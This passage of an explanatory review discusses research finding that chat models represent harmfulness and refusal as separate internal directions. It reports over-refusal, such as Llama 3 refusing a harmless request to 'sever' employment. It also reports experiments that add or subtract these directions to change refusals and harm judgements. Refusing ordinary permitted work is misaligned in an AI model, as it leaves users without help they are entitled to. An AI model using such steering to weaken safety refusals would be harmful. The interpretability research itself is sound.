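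The results were less clear for news articles on four topics. The model often produced a word that fitted the topic but wasn't a label in either prompt, such as "technology" for an article on science and technology. The correct category had transferred, but the model failed to convert it into the arbitrary label. Perhaps a category learned from ordinary text stays linked to its usual names even when the prompt assigns new ones.

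Apart from that complication, the experiment comes close to directly demonstrating association. The researchers could change which word the model used for a category without changing the category itself. But the model learned these labels from a prompt, which doesn't change its weights. Labels learned through many training steps could become more deeply integrated into the model's concepts.

### Harmfulness and refusal

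Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Although a refusal is a response rather than a category name, it works much like a target label here, because the model learns to produce it for one kind of request. Before this training, the model has probably learned a good deal about harm from ordinary text. Refusal training could reorganize the model's concept of harm around refusal, or it could only link the existing concept to refusal.

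Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2), each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these models, a few special markers come between the user's request and the answer. The researchers recorded activation vectors at the last token of the request and at the last marker. The vectors at both positions can contain information from the whole request.

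Most harmful requests are refused and most harmless ones accepted, so a simple comparison would mix the two properties. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at requests for which the model's response was wrong. Llama 3, for instance, refused to help a user who asked how to "sever" their employment with a company. For each layer and position, the researchers calculated the average vector *μ*₁ of refused harmful requests and the average vector *μ*₀ of accepted harmless ones. They then scored each of the other requests by

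*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*₁) − cos(*h*, *μ*₀).

A positive score means the request's vector is closer to those of refused harmful requests. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted had positive scores on average, and harmless ones that it refused had negative scores, so the vectors there grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and the vectors grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the reversal appeared only in later layers.

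The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction, which is the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. They also calculated a refusal direction, which is the average vector for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, measured at the last marker. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. By the earlier formula, erasing one would leave about 99.5 per cent of the other's length.

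Adding either direction to the model's activity could make it refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusals alone therefore couldn't show whether the two directions did different things.

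To separate them, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. A direction that makes the request seem more harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only encourages refusal should keep it at "No".

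Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The results were similar with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3.

These results are evidence for association because the effects are mainly one-way. Increasing the harmfulness signal can lead to refusal, as expected if the model has learned to map the concept to the response. The model's response also changes when the refusal signal is increased, but the model does not report harm as a result. If the model used the same representation for harmfulness and refusal, changing the refusal signal should also have changed its judgement of harm.

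Training also seems to have connected several partly different concepts of harm to much the same refusal response. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories of harm. For refusal directions, the average was 0.89.

The study can't show whether refusal training had already changed the concept of harm, because all three models had been through that training. Researchers would need to measure the harmfulness direction in the same model before and after refusal training.

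### Directions that reflect the prompts

A direction calculated from two sets of prompts includes everything that differs between them. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, calculates a refusal direction from 450 harmful prompts in one collection and 450 harmless prompts in another. The two sets differ in whether the model will refuse, but also in harmfulness and probably in subject and style.

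Suppose harmfulness lies along (1, 0) at some layer and refusal along (0, 1). If the model refuses every harmful prompt and accepts every harmless one, the difference between the average activations for the two groups is (1, 1), which lies at 45 degrees to both directions. Comparing refused harmful prompts with accepted harmful ones would give (0, 1), the refusal direction alone.

This objection also applies to Zhao and colleagues' directions. The researchers calculated both mainly from harmful requests that the models refused and harmless ones that they accepted, so the two directions differ mainly in the token position used. The low cosine similarity between them may partly mean that the model encodes the same information differently at different positions. The researchers separately scored requests that got the wrong response, and those results are better evidence that the positions encode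 different things.

The question about harm is even better evidence, but the comparison wasn't quite equal. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the final markers, because it had almost no effect otherwise. Some of the contrast could therefore come from where they intervened. In a further test, they calculated directions at several positions and added each to the same tokens. The direction from the end of the request had the strongest effect on the model's judgement of harm, which supports their reading.

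### Replications and counter-results from 2026

Newer work supports the separation between harm and refusal but complicates the idea of a single link from one to the other. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal signals in reasoning models. Adding a harmfulness direction to Qwen2.5-14B reversed only 33 per cent of its judgements, but this extends the causal result to a somewhat larger model.

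The same paper examined what refusal depends on in four models. The evidence favoured harmfulness in only two, and for one of those it was correlational. In a third model, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Refusal may be associated with different concepts in different models, even if its own code is separate in each.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that harmless prompts the model wrongly refused overlapped with prompts it accepted. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused prompts resembled other refused prompts at the last marker. Differences in the models, layers or token positions might explain the disagreement.

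Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified several refusal directions at different stages of its own training method. In each of three finished models, four to six of these directions could separately produce strong refusal of harmless prompts. That method may create more directions than ordinary training does, but if a model has several, testing one can't rule out that another overlaps with the model's concept of harm.

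The separation also varies between layers of a model. *HARC* (2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found them furthest apart in the late layers, with a similar structure in five model families. Where they are closer together, changing one would also change more of the other. The directions can interact even at right angles, because a later layer can combine them.

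More training could bring a label and a concept closer together. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT for only three passes through the data, while Papyan and colleagues, who reported neural collapse, trained their image networks for 300 or more. BERT may have kept part of its original arrangement because training stopped early. *HARC* proposes coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions to make safety training more robust. If such coupling works, the separation that Zhao and colleagues found depends on the training method, and a different one could make refusal part of the concept of harm.
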